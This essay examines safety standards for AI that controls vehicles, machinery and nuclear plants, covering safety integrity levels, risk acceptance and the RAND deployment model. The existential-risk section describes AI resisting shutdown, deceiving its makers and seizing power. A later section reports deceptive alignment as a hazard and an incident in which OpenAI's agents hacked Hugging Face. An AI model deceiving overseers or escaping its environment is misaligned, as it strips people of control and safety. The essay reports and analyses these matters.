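# Safety standards for AI that controls vehicles, heavy machinery and nuclear plants, and the contrast with fears of AI catastrophe

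## What it means for AI to control safety-critical equipment

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include railway signals, the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, the flight controls of an airliner and the device that warns a crane driver of an overload. For decades engineers have built such systems from mechanical parts, electronics and software that follows rules written by people. Artificial intelligence (AI) introduces learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written rules. To train one, a developer gives a program many examples, such as video from car-mounted cameras, and the program adjusts itself until its outputs fit them.

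Physical AI is AI that senses the physical world and acts on it through a machine. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) lists cars, industrial and service robots, medical systems and mining machinery among its uses, and says that trials look promising but adoption remains uneven. General-purpose AI can be used for many tasks, and includes the models behind chatbots and software agents. Many engineers argue that AI in charge of a vehicle or a reactor must meet a far higher standard of proof than a chatbot. Others would accept it as soon as it outperforms human operators, and some want nuclear-grade limits on general-purpose AI as well. All of them use terms that predate modern AI.

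### Advising, acting under supervision, acting alone

AI that only advises leaves it to a person to act. In a nuclear plant, for instance, a program might track a coolant pump's vibration and warn the control room that a bearing is wearing out. The operators then decide whether to stop the pump.

AI that acts under supervision operates the machine while a person watches and can step in. A haul truck in a mine may steer itself along the pit road with a human controller ready to stop it. Similarly, many ordinary cars keep their lane on motorways while the driver remains responsible.

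When AI acts alone, nobody is there to catch its mistakes as they happen. Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive* cites Waymo's self-driving cars and Tesla's Robotaxi as evidence that AI can act alone on public roads.

The car industry uses a finer scale, with six levels from 0 to 5. The levels differ largely in who handles the fallback, which means taking over when the machine meets something it cannot manage. At Level 2, as Exponent explains, the human does this. At Level 4, the system must handle both the driving and the fallback. It must also stay within its operational design domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and tasks in which its makers designed it to work safely. A warehouse robot's domain might be mapped aisles with known lighting and floor conditions. Even if the robot never made a mistake in those aisles, that would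 not show that it was safe on a loading dock.

Advice can be safety-critical too. In its guide to IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) counts a decision-support tool as safety-related if its errors affect safety. If operators rely on the pump monitor and it misses a failing bearing, the harm may be no smaller than if the monitor controlled the pump itself.

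### Hazards, safety functions and safety cases

Engineers distinguish between hazard and risk, which mean much the same thing in everyday speech. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) uses "hazard" to mean a condition that can lead to harm. Risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. A loaded truck with weak brakes at the top of a ramp is a hazard. The risk depends on how often trucks use the ramp, whether anyone works at the bottom, and what a runaway truck would do to them.

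A safety function is meant to prevent a hazard or limit its harm. The IEC gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A hazard analysis establishes that when someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. A risk assessment then establishes how dependable this safety function must be, based on whether a failure would bruise the operator's hand or amputate it, and whether people lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month.

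The safety function includes everything needed to stop the blade, from the switch through the circuit to the motor and brake. The same is true when one part is a learned component. If a robot must stop when a person comes near, the safety function includes the camera, the model that recognises people, the wiring and the brakes. If a brake sticks, the robot may fail to stop even if the model is excellent.

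Safety in this sense also differs from doing the job well. Khlaaf gives two requirements for an automated car. It must get into the correct lane for its next turn, and it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement on every trip and still cause crashes. Khlaaf objects that AI developers often use "safety" to mean that a model does what people intend, when a system can do that and still hurt someone.

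Engineers bring the evidence together in a safety case, which regulators often use as a basis for approval. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting. A safety case therefore applies only to the system's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to work in. A case for driverless trucks in a dry open pit, for example, would need fresh evidence before the trucks moved to a mine with snow and fog.

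### Random and systematic failure

Hardware often fails at random, as when a relay corrodes, a seal hardens or radiation upsets a circuit. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but engineers can work out the average time between failures by observing thousands of identical parts. Backups can make such failures much less dangerous. If two valves each fail once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same demand only once in a million.

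Systematic failures, by contrast, come from the design, so they recur whenever the triggering conditions recur, and only a change to the design (or to something like the operating instructions) removes them. Software fails in this way because code does not wear out. In Khlaaf's example, two processes in a program wrongly use the same stored value at the same moment. The program may run for months before this happens. Every copy of the program has the flaw, so a backup computer running the same code may well fail at the same instant. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one condition makes several parts or machines fail at once.

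Learned components fail systematically too. Suppose a vision model's training data included few examples of workers carrying large sheets of plywood, and the model does not recognise the shape as a person. The camera and chip work, and the program runs as its developers left it. Yet any truck with that model is liable to miss such a worker, and adding a second copy of the model offers little protection. Exponent calls this functional insufficiency, meaning that a system behaves as designed but the design is inadequate for real-world conditions.

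A learned component has no faulty line of code for engineers to find and correct. They usually fix it with more training, which can alter its behaviour elsewhere. Some AI systems also give different outputs on similar occasions, which can look like random failure, but the cause lies in the design and the training data, and statistics about worn parts do not capture it. Khlaaf concludes that methods made for random hardware faults are unsuited to software and even less suited to AI. Such systematic failures still occur at some rate in use. That rate depends on how often the triggering conditions occur, so it can change when the machine moves to a new site, even if the software stays the same.

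### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by how rarely they may fail. The grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs), run from 1 (the least strict) to 4. A function that is used only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, is graded by the chance that it fails when needed. Khlaaf and Myers West give the following bands.

| Level | Chance of failure on each demand | Factor by which the function reduces the risk |
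|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Each level is ten times stricter than the one before. If a plant needs its emergency shutdown about once a year, a shutdown system that just meets SIL 1 would fail about once a decade, while one that just meets SIL 4 would fail about once in 10,000 years.

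The standard has a separate scale, in dangerous failures per hour, for functions in continuous or frequent use. Steering, for example, works all the time, so a failure rate per demand makes little sense for it. On the hourly scale, SIL 1 allows between one in a million and one in 100,000 per hour, and SIL 4 allows between one in a billion and one in 100 million. The guide's blade cover has to meet SIL 2, and the hourly scale applies if operators lift it many times a day.

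A SIL applies to a single safety function, so calling a whole truck "SIL 3" is imprecise. However, when one system carries out several safety functions that are not sufficiently independent of each other, IEC applies the strictest level among them to the entire system. A single neural network that handled both a minor alarm and the detection of people in a truck's path would therefore have to meet the level for detecting people throughout.

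The percentages describe the whole function. Engineers can support them for valves and relays with records of past failures, but software has no equivalent record of wear. The standard therefore requires engineers to specify, build and check a system more rigorously as the level rises. It is much harder to determine whether any such process can justify a figure like 0.01% for a learned component.

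### How much risk is acceptable

These grades do not settle how much danger people should have to accept. *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"* (Cornwell and Meyer, 1997) traces much of the early work on that question to the 1960s, when electric utilities proposed nuclear plants and the public asked whether they were safe. Regulators at the time had no method for calculating an answer. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they assumed certain severe accidents, estimated the consequences cautiously and required several layers of protection. Nobody quantified the remaining risk, and a method for doing so arrived only in 1975, with a large government study of reactor accidents.

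The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr was among those who proposed numerical limits. In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1981), he suggested an upper bound of about 1 death per 10,000 people per year, which he took to match the routine risks people normally accept. His target for designers was 1 in 100 million, or about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone runs from natural hazards. (The abstract also gives this target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but the correct figure is 0.01.) In a town of 100,000 people, the upper bound would allow ten deaths a year and the target one death in a thousand years.

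Starr left the wide gap on purpose, because engineers can estimate a reactor's risk only by calculation, and the calculation may be badly wrong. If designers aim for a risk 10,000 times below the bound, the true risk can be 1,000 times higher than they think and still be within the bound.

His proposal was one of several, and the commission chose a different form. In 1983 it adopted an objective for a two-year trial. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the existing risk of sudden accidental death. The commission set the same percentage for cancer deaths, generally among people living within 50 miles.

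Limits of this sort can apply to individual risk, the yearly chance that a given person dies, or to societal risk, which concerns events that kill many people at once. Two plants could each have 1,000 neighbours who face a yearly chance of death of 1 in 100,000. One plant might kill a single neighbour about once a century, while the other has an accident once every 100,000 years on average that kills all 1,000. Individual risk is the same at both, but most people would not find them equally acceptable. For much the same reason, the commission's advisory committee on reactors proposed in 1980 giving some extra weight to rare accidents with many early deaths.

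The right size for that weight cannot be calculated. Khlaaf and Myers West stress Starr's view that in a democracy, technical experts should only measure the risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept.

British regulators sort risks into three regions. The scheme comes from *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, a 1992 document from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and is summarised in HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which means that the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is out of proportion to the benefit. Getting a risk just below the upper limit is therefore not enough. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended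 the scheme beyond the nuclear industry.

According to the safety consultancy Risktec, the maximum tolerable risk generally used for hazardous industries is a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. The broadly acceptable level is 1 in a million for both. The maximum for the public is the same as Starr's upper bound.

The SIL table can be used to convert a limit on the risk to people into a required level. Suppose an unprotected machine would kill a nearby worker about once in 200 years, and the target is a risk of 1 in a million per year. The safety function must then cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, which falls in SIL 3. The same level applies whether a relay or a neural network performs the function, because the level depends on what happens when the function fails.

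### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In discussions of AI, the usual concern is loss of control, in which a system does things its operators did not authorise and cannot readily stop or reverse. Critics call the extreme scenarios science fiction. In these, a machine far more capable than people resists being switched off, deceives its makers, and seizes power or kills everyone in pursuit of a goal nobody meant to give it.

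Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, call such risks speculative and argue that AI companies invoke them while abandoning established safety thresholds. Their argument is separate from the principle that the standard of proof should rise with the harm a failure can do. A person can accept that principle for haul trucks and reactors whether they think extinction is likely, unlikely or impossible to judge. Extinction scenarios are hard to place on scales like Starr's because there are no past cases from which to estimate a frequency, but the lack of an estimate is not evidence that the risk is small.

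## The case for a much higher bar when AI controls machines

Steven Shladover has researched transport technology for more than 50 years and helped found the California PATH programme at Berkeley. In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, he argues that excitement about language models has inflated expectations of driverless cars. Language models arrange words into sentences, but driving software can kill its passengers and anyone else on the road. In his view, it must therefore meet "much higher standards of accuracy and dependability" than the models behind phone and desktop apps.

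Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) who had previously spent 20 years designing and testing unmanned systems, makes the same demand. Shladover stresses how different the two technologies are, but Cummings argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that they work on the same principle. Both use statistics to guess what comes next, whether a word or a steering input, and neither understands the situation it is in. Her concern is the result of a wrong guess, because a self-driving car "can kill you", whereas a language model may produce nonsense.

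Her version is stronger because it does not depend on any claim about how the two kinds of AI work internally. Two systems could run identical models and still need different standards of proof if only one of them controls brakes.

Neither Cummings nor Shladover wants to stop the technology, and Cummings calls it irresponsible to demand a ban or even a pause. Shladover wants developers to run their cars only where they have been shown to be safe, report every crash and near miss, and get a regulator to approve a safety case before deployment. He also thinks driving software cannot rely on machine learning alone and needs explicit rules as guardrails. One such rule might prevent a car from pulling out while its radar detects an obstacle within braking distance, regardless of the learned model's output.

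### Four premises

The argument starts from the severity of the harm. Machines were killing people long before they contained modern AI. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) describes the death of Robert Williams, aged 25, at a Ford casting plant in 1979. Staff thought a robot was working too slowly and asked him to climb into a storage rack to help. The one-ton machine kept moving silently and struck his head. Schneier and Ottenheimer cite 41 recorded deaths from workplace robots in the United States between 1992 and 2017, and think the true number is probably higher. Most of those robots presumably followed fixed programs, so the deaths are evidence about heavy moving machinery rather than about AI.

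Khlaaf and Myers West recount a way of valuing harm, described by the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, that treats one person disabled for a year as worse than 365 people each disabled for a day. Starr thought democracies judge risks partly this way. By this measure, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could waste more human time in a week than a faulty robot arm takes from its victim and still do less harm.

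Physical harm also tends to be permanent. A user can ask a chatbot to replace a bad paragraph, and an app developer can release a rough product and fix it as complaints come in. Shladover objects to companies that bring this habit of "moving fast and breaking things" to public roads, where people may be hurt. OpenAI, which develops chatbots, applies similar criteria to biological weapons and cyberattacks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to risks that are, among other things, severe and "instantaneous or irremediable".

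A person also has too little time to check the output. Cummings notes that the AI in a car brakes, accelerates and changes lanes without waiting for the driver's orders. At 100 kilometres per hour, the car covers about 28 metres every second. Someone reading a chatbot's answer can spend hours checking it. If a careful reader catches 99 of every 100 mistakes, the model can make a hundred times as many mistakes as an unchecked one for the same amount of harm. Without the reader, the model or some other automatic safeguard has to provide that hundredfold reduction in harmful mistakes.

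A crash in June 2022 shows that a driverless car cannot always stop safely when its software makes a mistake. A robotaxi from Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, began a left turn between two cars. Cummings reports that it wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn, which was physically impossible at that car's speed. The robotaxi braked hard and stopped in the middle of the junction, and the oncoming car hit it, injuring passengers in both. A chatbot that is unsure can decline to answer, and a saw can cut its motor, but stopping was the worst choice available to the Cruise car.

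The remaining premise is that bystanders never agreed to the risk. Passengers choose to get into a driverless taxi, but the risk also falls, as Shladover says, on everybody else who shares the road. In hazardous industries, the maximum tolerable risk of death is already generally ten times lower for the public than for workers, though consent is surely not the only reason. This premise is fairly weak on its own, because pedestrians never agreed to the risk from human drivers either, and a language model can also harm people who never used it, such as patients whose doctor relies on its summary.

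The severity of the possible harm matters most. A system that picks advertisements for web pages makes each choice in milliseconds, nobody can review or reverse its choices, and the people who see the results never agreed to any of it. Yet nobody asks for a safety case, because a badly chosen advertisement does little damage. When software calculates the loads on a bridge, engineers have months to check its output and can change the design before anyone builds it, but the standard of proof remains high because a collapse would kill people. Severity determines how dependable the whole arrangement must be, while the time available for checking determines how much of that dependability has to come from the machine.

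### What the crash figures demand

Shladover uses NHTSA statistics to show how dependable a driving system would have to be. American drivers have a fatal crash about once every 3.6 million hours of driving and an injury crash about once every 61,000 hours. The last row of the table uses an invented figure of 600 safety-relevant decisions an hour.

| | Fatal crash | Injury crash |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of driving per crash | 3.6 million | 61,000 |
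| Years of nonstop driving per crash | 411 | 7 |
| Crashes per million hours | 0.28 | 16 |
| Decisions per crash, at 600 an hour | 2.2 billion | 37 million |

A model that is wrong once in 10,000 decisions would be excellent for a chatbot. In a vehicle, it might make ten safety-relevant decisions a minute, or 600 an hour, such as whether a person at the kerb is about to step out. It would then make a mistake about every 17 hours. To match the human injury rate, no more than one in about 37 million of its decisions could end in an injury.

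Comparing 10,000 with 37 million makes the gap look larger than it is, because most mistakes do no harm. The model may correct itself on the next camera image, or another driver may brake. The hypothetical model would match human drivers if only one in about 3,700 of its mistakes injured anyone. A developer can therefore make mistakes rarer, or add other sensors and fixed rules that catch nearly all of them, as Shladover's guardrails do. Neither approach is safe if the mistakes come in clusters. A model that fails to recognise a worker carrying a sheet of plywood will probably fail on the next few images too.

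Self-driving cars that were only as safe as human drivers would still crash often enough for people to notice. At the human crash rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have an injury crash about every six days and a fatal crash about once a year.

The human driving record is a less demanding target than it sounds when compared with the safety integrity levels (SILs). The fatal crash rate, about 2.8 in 10 million per hour, falls in the band for SIL 2. The injury crash rate, about 1.6 in 100,000 per hour, is slightly worse than SIL 1 allows. The comparison is loose because a SIL limits the dangerous failures of one safety function, while a crash can have many causes. Still, engineers routinely specify rates like these for simple functions. Shladover claims that they are extremely difficult to achieve with complex software, particularly in affordable, mass-produced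 systems.

Shladover does not state the year of his data or how he estimated the hours, so his figures are best treated as rough estimates. He also calls the American crash rate "remarkably low", which is true only in comparison with how often software fails. Smith (2026), in *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, told a US Senate committee that driving in the United States is twice as deadly as in Canada or Australia. He said that, as a South Carolinian, he is ten times as likely to die in a crash as his friends in the United Kingdom. Part of the gap with the United Kingdom may come from differences in how much people drive. If regulators used Canadian or Australian roads as the benchmark, the standard for fatal crashes would be about twice as strict as Shladover's figure suggests.

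### Safety and alignment

Heidy Khlaaf also complains about the word "safety". According to AI Now Institute's *Heidy Khlaaf*, she has led safety audits of systems ranging from drones to large nuclear plants, as well as the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. She therefore knows both the AI industry, which she criticises, and the safety-critical industry she holds up as an example.

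AI developers often treat safety as a matter of alignment, which means designing a system so that its goals and behaviour fit human values. To Khlaaf, alignment is a system requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do, and a system that meets it can still hurt someone. Suppose a warehouse wants its robots to deliver parts quickly, and they learn to take corners at full speed. The robots are doing what their owner asked, and the request itself creates the danger to people coming round the corner.

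Khlaaf goes further and says that alignment should not count as part of safety at all. Developers who specify values meant to prevent harm would still need a risk assessment and independent oversight, because well-meant specifications also have unforeseen consequences. This seems right for a car or a warehouse robot, but alignment and safety are harder to separate when the danger comes from the goals a system has acquired. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), by safety assurance researchers at York, describes a wrongly specified goal as a well-established hazard. If this is right, aligning a system does not make it safe, but misalignment still belongs in the hazard analysis.

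The same approach explains why Khlaaf and Myers West keep extinction scenarios out of safety engineering. Khlaaf compares assessing AI to certifying aircraft. Regulators approve a particular design against specific airworthiness requirements, and nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. A general-purpose model has no operational design domain, so she calls evaluating its overall risk "intractable" and proposes assessing each use separately.

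A scenario in which AI kills everyone has no defined use, no record of past failures from which to calculate a rate, and no test that would show an inspector the danger had gone. Khlaaf and Myers West give examples from developers' own documents, such as the claim that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe". The developers attach no numerical threshold to this claim and do not define "catastrophe". By contrast, anyone with the right instruments can check that a blade stops within one second of someone lifting its cover.

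Cummings sets these scenarios aside for another reason. Writing in 2023, she complained of "Chicken Littles who claim machines have achieved the ability to outsmart humans". That is a factual judgement about the machines of that time, and it could become outdated as machines improve. Khlaaf and Myers West's objection is about what anyone can verify, so it does not depend on how capable the latest model is.

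### The charge that developers redefined safety

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", by which they mean keeping the terms of safety engineering but changing what they refer to. Their main example is the safety case. Google DeepMind's safety framework describes a robustness target that the company sets on the basis of a safety case. Khlaaf and Myers West say this order is backwards, because society should first decide how much risk it will tolerate, analysts should turn that decision into a threshold, and the safety case should then show that the system meets it. A developer that derives the threshold from its own safety case is setting the standard its own system has to meet.

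In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use "red-teaming" to mean probing a model until it produces harmful outputs and then adjusting it. Khlaaf and Myers West regard this as closer to stress testing, and they say it cannot support a safety claim unless the testers know where the system will operate.

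Their paper is about military AI, and they worry that familiar terms will mislead the officials who approve it. They also reject average human performance as the threshold. The political question underlying the dispute over terms is who may decide how many deaths are acceptable, and they think developers have taken that decision over from elected bodies. Khlaaf has continued this criticism since. In its notes to *Computer Says Kill*, an episode with her, the podcast Computer Says Maybe accuses the industry of shrinking an established field of expertise.

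Feakins and colleagues examine the technical part of the charge and largely agree with it. They find that safety cases for the most advanced AI models tend to be written after development and to rest on tests that found nothing dangerous. They point out that an aviation system is safe to deploy because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. In one published template, the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no explanation of why those results justify it.

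Yet they think the fault can be repaired, and they sketch a safety case of their own for two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. The other is a model that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, they list controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. They expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to struggle with such models, so their sketch shows what a proper case might look like, but not that a developer could complete one.

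The developers reply, reasonably, that a general-purpose model acquires new abilities during training and nobody can list all its uses in advance, so they examine what it can do and put several layers of protection around it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI's September 2026 statement that it treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits there that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is hard because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

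OpenAI has moved close to Khlaaf's position on alignment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concedes that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. OpenAI therefore depends on isolated computer environments and monitoring during training, and it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national safety requirements.

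The reply became stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI now says the incident showed that it should not rely on sealed environments alone. An assessment that began only after someone had chosen a use for the model would have missed this danger, which arose earlier. This is a good argument against assessing AI only use by use, but not against safety cases, which Feakins and colleagues want to start with development and continue until the system is retired.

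Other parts of the reply are weaker. Lehane wants the national requirements to be "capability-based", but Khlaaf and Myers West object to measuring general capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that ISO 42001, an international standard, informs its approach. Khlaaf classes that standard as a risk management framework, which helps an organisation keep track of its risks, and complains that people confuse such frameworks with an assessment of what a particular system might do. A reactor operator could hardly start up while its safety case was still an aspiration. Some AI safety researchers recognise the gap between their field and engineering. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, an account of a July meeting of nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities and governments, describes a field trying to become more like engineering and "discovering how far it still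 has to go".

### How far the premises reach

If severity is the main reason for a higher bar, the bar should depend on the consequences of a failure, wherever it occurs. Khlaaf's own risk index works this way, and its severity categories cover general-purpose models. Radicalisation or discrimination that may lead to physical or mental harm falls in the second-highest category. She puts an image classifier that misses skin cancer in people with darker skin in the same category, although it controls no machinery. A robot vacuum cleaner would presumably rank much lower. Setting a higher bar for machines than for chatbots is a useful shorthand for many present uses, but the four premises do not support it as a general rule.

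Schneier and Ottenheimer also do not support exempting models that have no stated purpose. They cite a *Time* report that OpenAI lobbied European officials against classing models like ChatGPT as "high risk", supposedly because it did not intend them for high-risk uses. They compare this to the owners of the Titanic asking to skip the lifeboat inspection because the ship was a "general purpose" vessel that could also sail in warm waters.

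The two fields use the word "catastrophic" differently. In Khlaaf's index, a single death is enough to count as catastrophic. One influential proposal for AI safety cases, which Feakins and colleagues discuss, reserves the word for thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

Extinction would satisfy the premises more fully than any accident with a haul truck, because nothing could be more severe or less reversible and hardly anyone would have agreed to the risk. Leaving it out therefore requires a further claim about likelihood, but the usual method of combining probability with severity is hard to apply here. Feakins and colleagues observe that if there were even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite and the resulting risk would outweigh every other. They suggest the British ALARP principle, but that weighs the cost of precautions against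 their benefit, and no cost is too high to prevent an infinite harm. Someone would still have to put a finite value on the loss and estimate its probability.

The lack of a failure rate does not show that the danger is fictional. Khlaaf says that determining the probability of failure is an open problem for AI systems generally, including those in cars. She concludes that developers have not yet proved their systems safe, not that car crashes are imaginary. The same reasoning would lead to the same conclusion about loss of control.

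Engineers can't be expected to rule out every imaginable disaster before switching a system on. Shladover asks that a safety case cover the "reasonably foreseeable" hazards. Whether loss of control over a highly capable AI is reasonably foreseeable depends on what such systems can do and how well people can contain them, and road crash statistics can't settle either question.

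## The case for accepting AI once it is safer than a human operator

A high standard of proof carries its own risk, because people go on driving while developers try to meet it. Mark Rosekind made this point in 2016, when he was the chief regulator at NHTSA. Some 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before, and he asked how many more would die while everyone waited for perfect machines. On this view, a machine should be judged against the human baseline, which is the accident rate of human operators doing the same task in the same conditions. Delaying a machine that beats this baseline would lead to more deaths.

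A neurosurgeon recently made the same case in the New York Times. Researchers end a medical trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving patients a placebo, and the surgeon thinks driverless cars call for similar urgency. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier says the article sounds as if Waymo had paid for it, but he finds the argument compelling.

People who hold this view can agree with Shladover and Cummings that a crash is far worse than a bad paragraph from a chatbot, but they add that a crash is just as bad when a human is driving.

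### The RAND model

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy research organisation, tried to put numbers on the cost of waiting. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list what a user of their model has to assume:

- how much people would drive if there were no driverless cars, and how much safer ordinary cars would become
- when driverless cars arrive, how fast they spread and whether they lead people to travel more
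- how safe driverless cars are at first, how quickly they improve, and whether owners can upgrade older ones.

From these assumptions the model calculates road deaths for each year, with and without driverless cars. It does not predict any of the inputs.

RAND's main study of self-driving cars, *The Enemy of Good*, compared allowing them when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that early release saved more lives in the short term in most of the 500 possible futures the researchers examined. In the long term, waiting never saved more lives, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

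One pair of scenarios shows how such a gap arises. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of all miles driven after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist that the cars be nearly perfect, and sales begin in 2040. Buyers are keener by then, and the cars reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070.

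The late cars become nearly perfect only about five years after the early ones, so faster learning probably explains just part of the difference. Much of the rest must come from how slowly people replace their cars, which leaves a fleet that starts to spread in 2040 far behind one that started earlier.

RAND says that driving software improves with experience of different roads and weather, and that small test fleets with safety drivers gain this experience slowly. If developers could get the same improvement from simulation or supervised testing, holding the cars back would do less harm.

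The assumption about travel also matters. If cars were 10% safer per mile but led people to travel 12% more, slightly more people would die.

RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company that develops self-driving vehicles, and says this did not influence the peer-reviewed report. Kalra said that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry, so the right threshold for regulators to allow self-driving cars is probably between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect.

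### A worked example

The neurosurgeon puts recent American road deaths at more than 39,000 a year. Suppose the total would stay at 39,000 if people did all the driving, and that driverless cars take over a tenth of the driving as soon as regulators allow them. Without the driverless cars, that tenth would account for 3,900 deaths a year. The table shows how many of those deaths the cars would prevent over 30 years, assuming that any improvement is steady and stops at 90%.

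| Policy | Years 1–10 | Years 11–30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now at 10% safer, no improvement | 3,900 | 7,800 | 11,700 |
| Release now at 10% safer, 90% safer after ten years | 19,500 | 70,200 | 89,700 |
| Wait ten years, release at 90% safer | 0 | 70,200 | 70,200 |
| Release now at 10% *more dangerous*, 90% safer after ten years | 15,600 | 70,200 | 85,800 |

Early release saves 19,500 more lives than waiting if the cars improve quickly, but 58,500 fewer if they never improve. The two policies save the same number of lives if the early cars take about 22 years to become 90% safer, so early release can save more lives even if it slows the technology down considerably. Early release is more vulnerable to the backlash that Kalra feared. Once the cars are 90% safer, each year without them means 3,510 more deaths, so a ban of about five and a half years would cancel the 19,500-life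 advantage.

The last row shows that deploying cars that start out worse than human drivers also saves more lives than waiting, provided they improve fast enough, although they would kill about 195 extra people in the first year. The arithmetic therefore doesn't make the human accident rate a natural threshold. Anyone who wants to keep it as a minimum needs another reason, such as that nobody should face extra danger today so that other people will be safer later.

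The most lenient threshold, a 10% improvement in safety, is also the hardest to verify because smaller improvements take more driving to detect.

### How much safer the public wants driverless cars to be

Driverless cars can save lives only if people use them, and many people say they would refuse one that was only slightly safer than the average driver. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, surveyed 1,745 Americans, asking about half to imagine that Uber and Lyft offered self-driving cars and the rest to imagine human drivers with known safety records. Respondents set the lowest level of safety they would accept, from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the level in RAND's most permissive policy.

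One reason people want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers is that they think highly of their own driving. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated their own driving higher also wanted the car to be safer.

Shariff and colleagues then tested whether correcting this belief would lower the demand. They told half of 1,925 online workers that most people overrate themselves. Those workers ranked their own driving about 12 percentile points lower than the others did. They also became more willing to ride with less safe human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars hardly changed. On average, participants wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. Overconfidence is therefore only part of the explanation, and people also seem to hold machines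 to a higher standard.

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China using a less direct method. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated it with 549 people in South Korea. Each participant considered either human-driven or self-driving cars and rated how acceptable various accident rates would be, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. The researchers then calculated the death rate that a given share of each group would accept. The rate for self-driving cars was about a fifth of the rate for human drivers, which the researchers summarise as a demand for self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe.

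A follow-up study supported this figure. In it, 120 South Koreans who were told that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver accepted its risk about as readily as another group accepted the risk of an ordinary taxi, though the self-driving taxi still frightened them more.

These answers are a poor guide to what people accept in practice. Half of the South Korean participants would accept human drivers only if the death rate were about an eighth of the real one, and half of the Chinese participants only if it were about a ninetieth. Yet people in both countries use the roads every day. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, adds that the Chinese questionnaire gave American accident rates about a quarter of the official ones, which may have biased the answers.

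A newer British survey found people much easier to satisfy. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports on a representative sample of 1,000 people whom the consultancy DG Cities questioned in December 2024. It asked whether they would use an automated vehicle at various levels of safety compared with a "competent and careful" human driver:

| Safety of the vehicle | Would use it |
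|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | about 75% |

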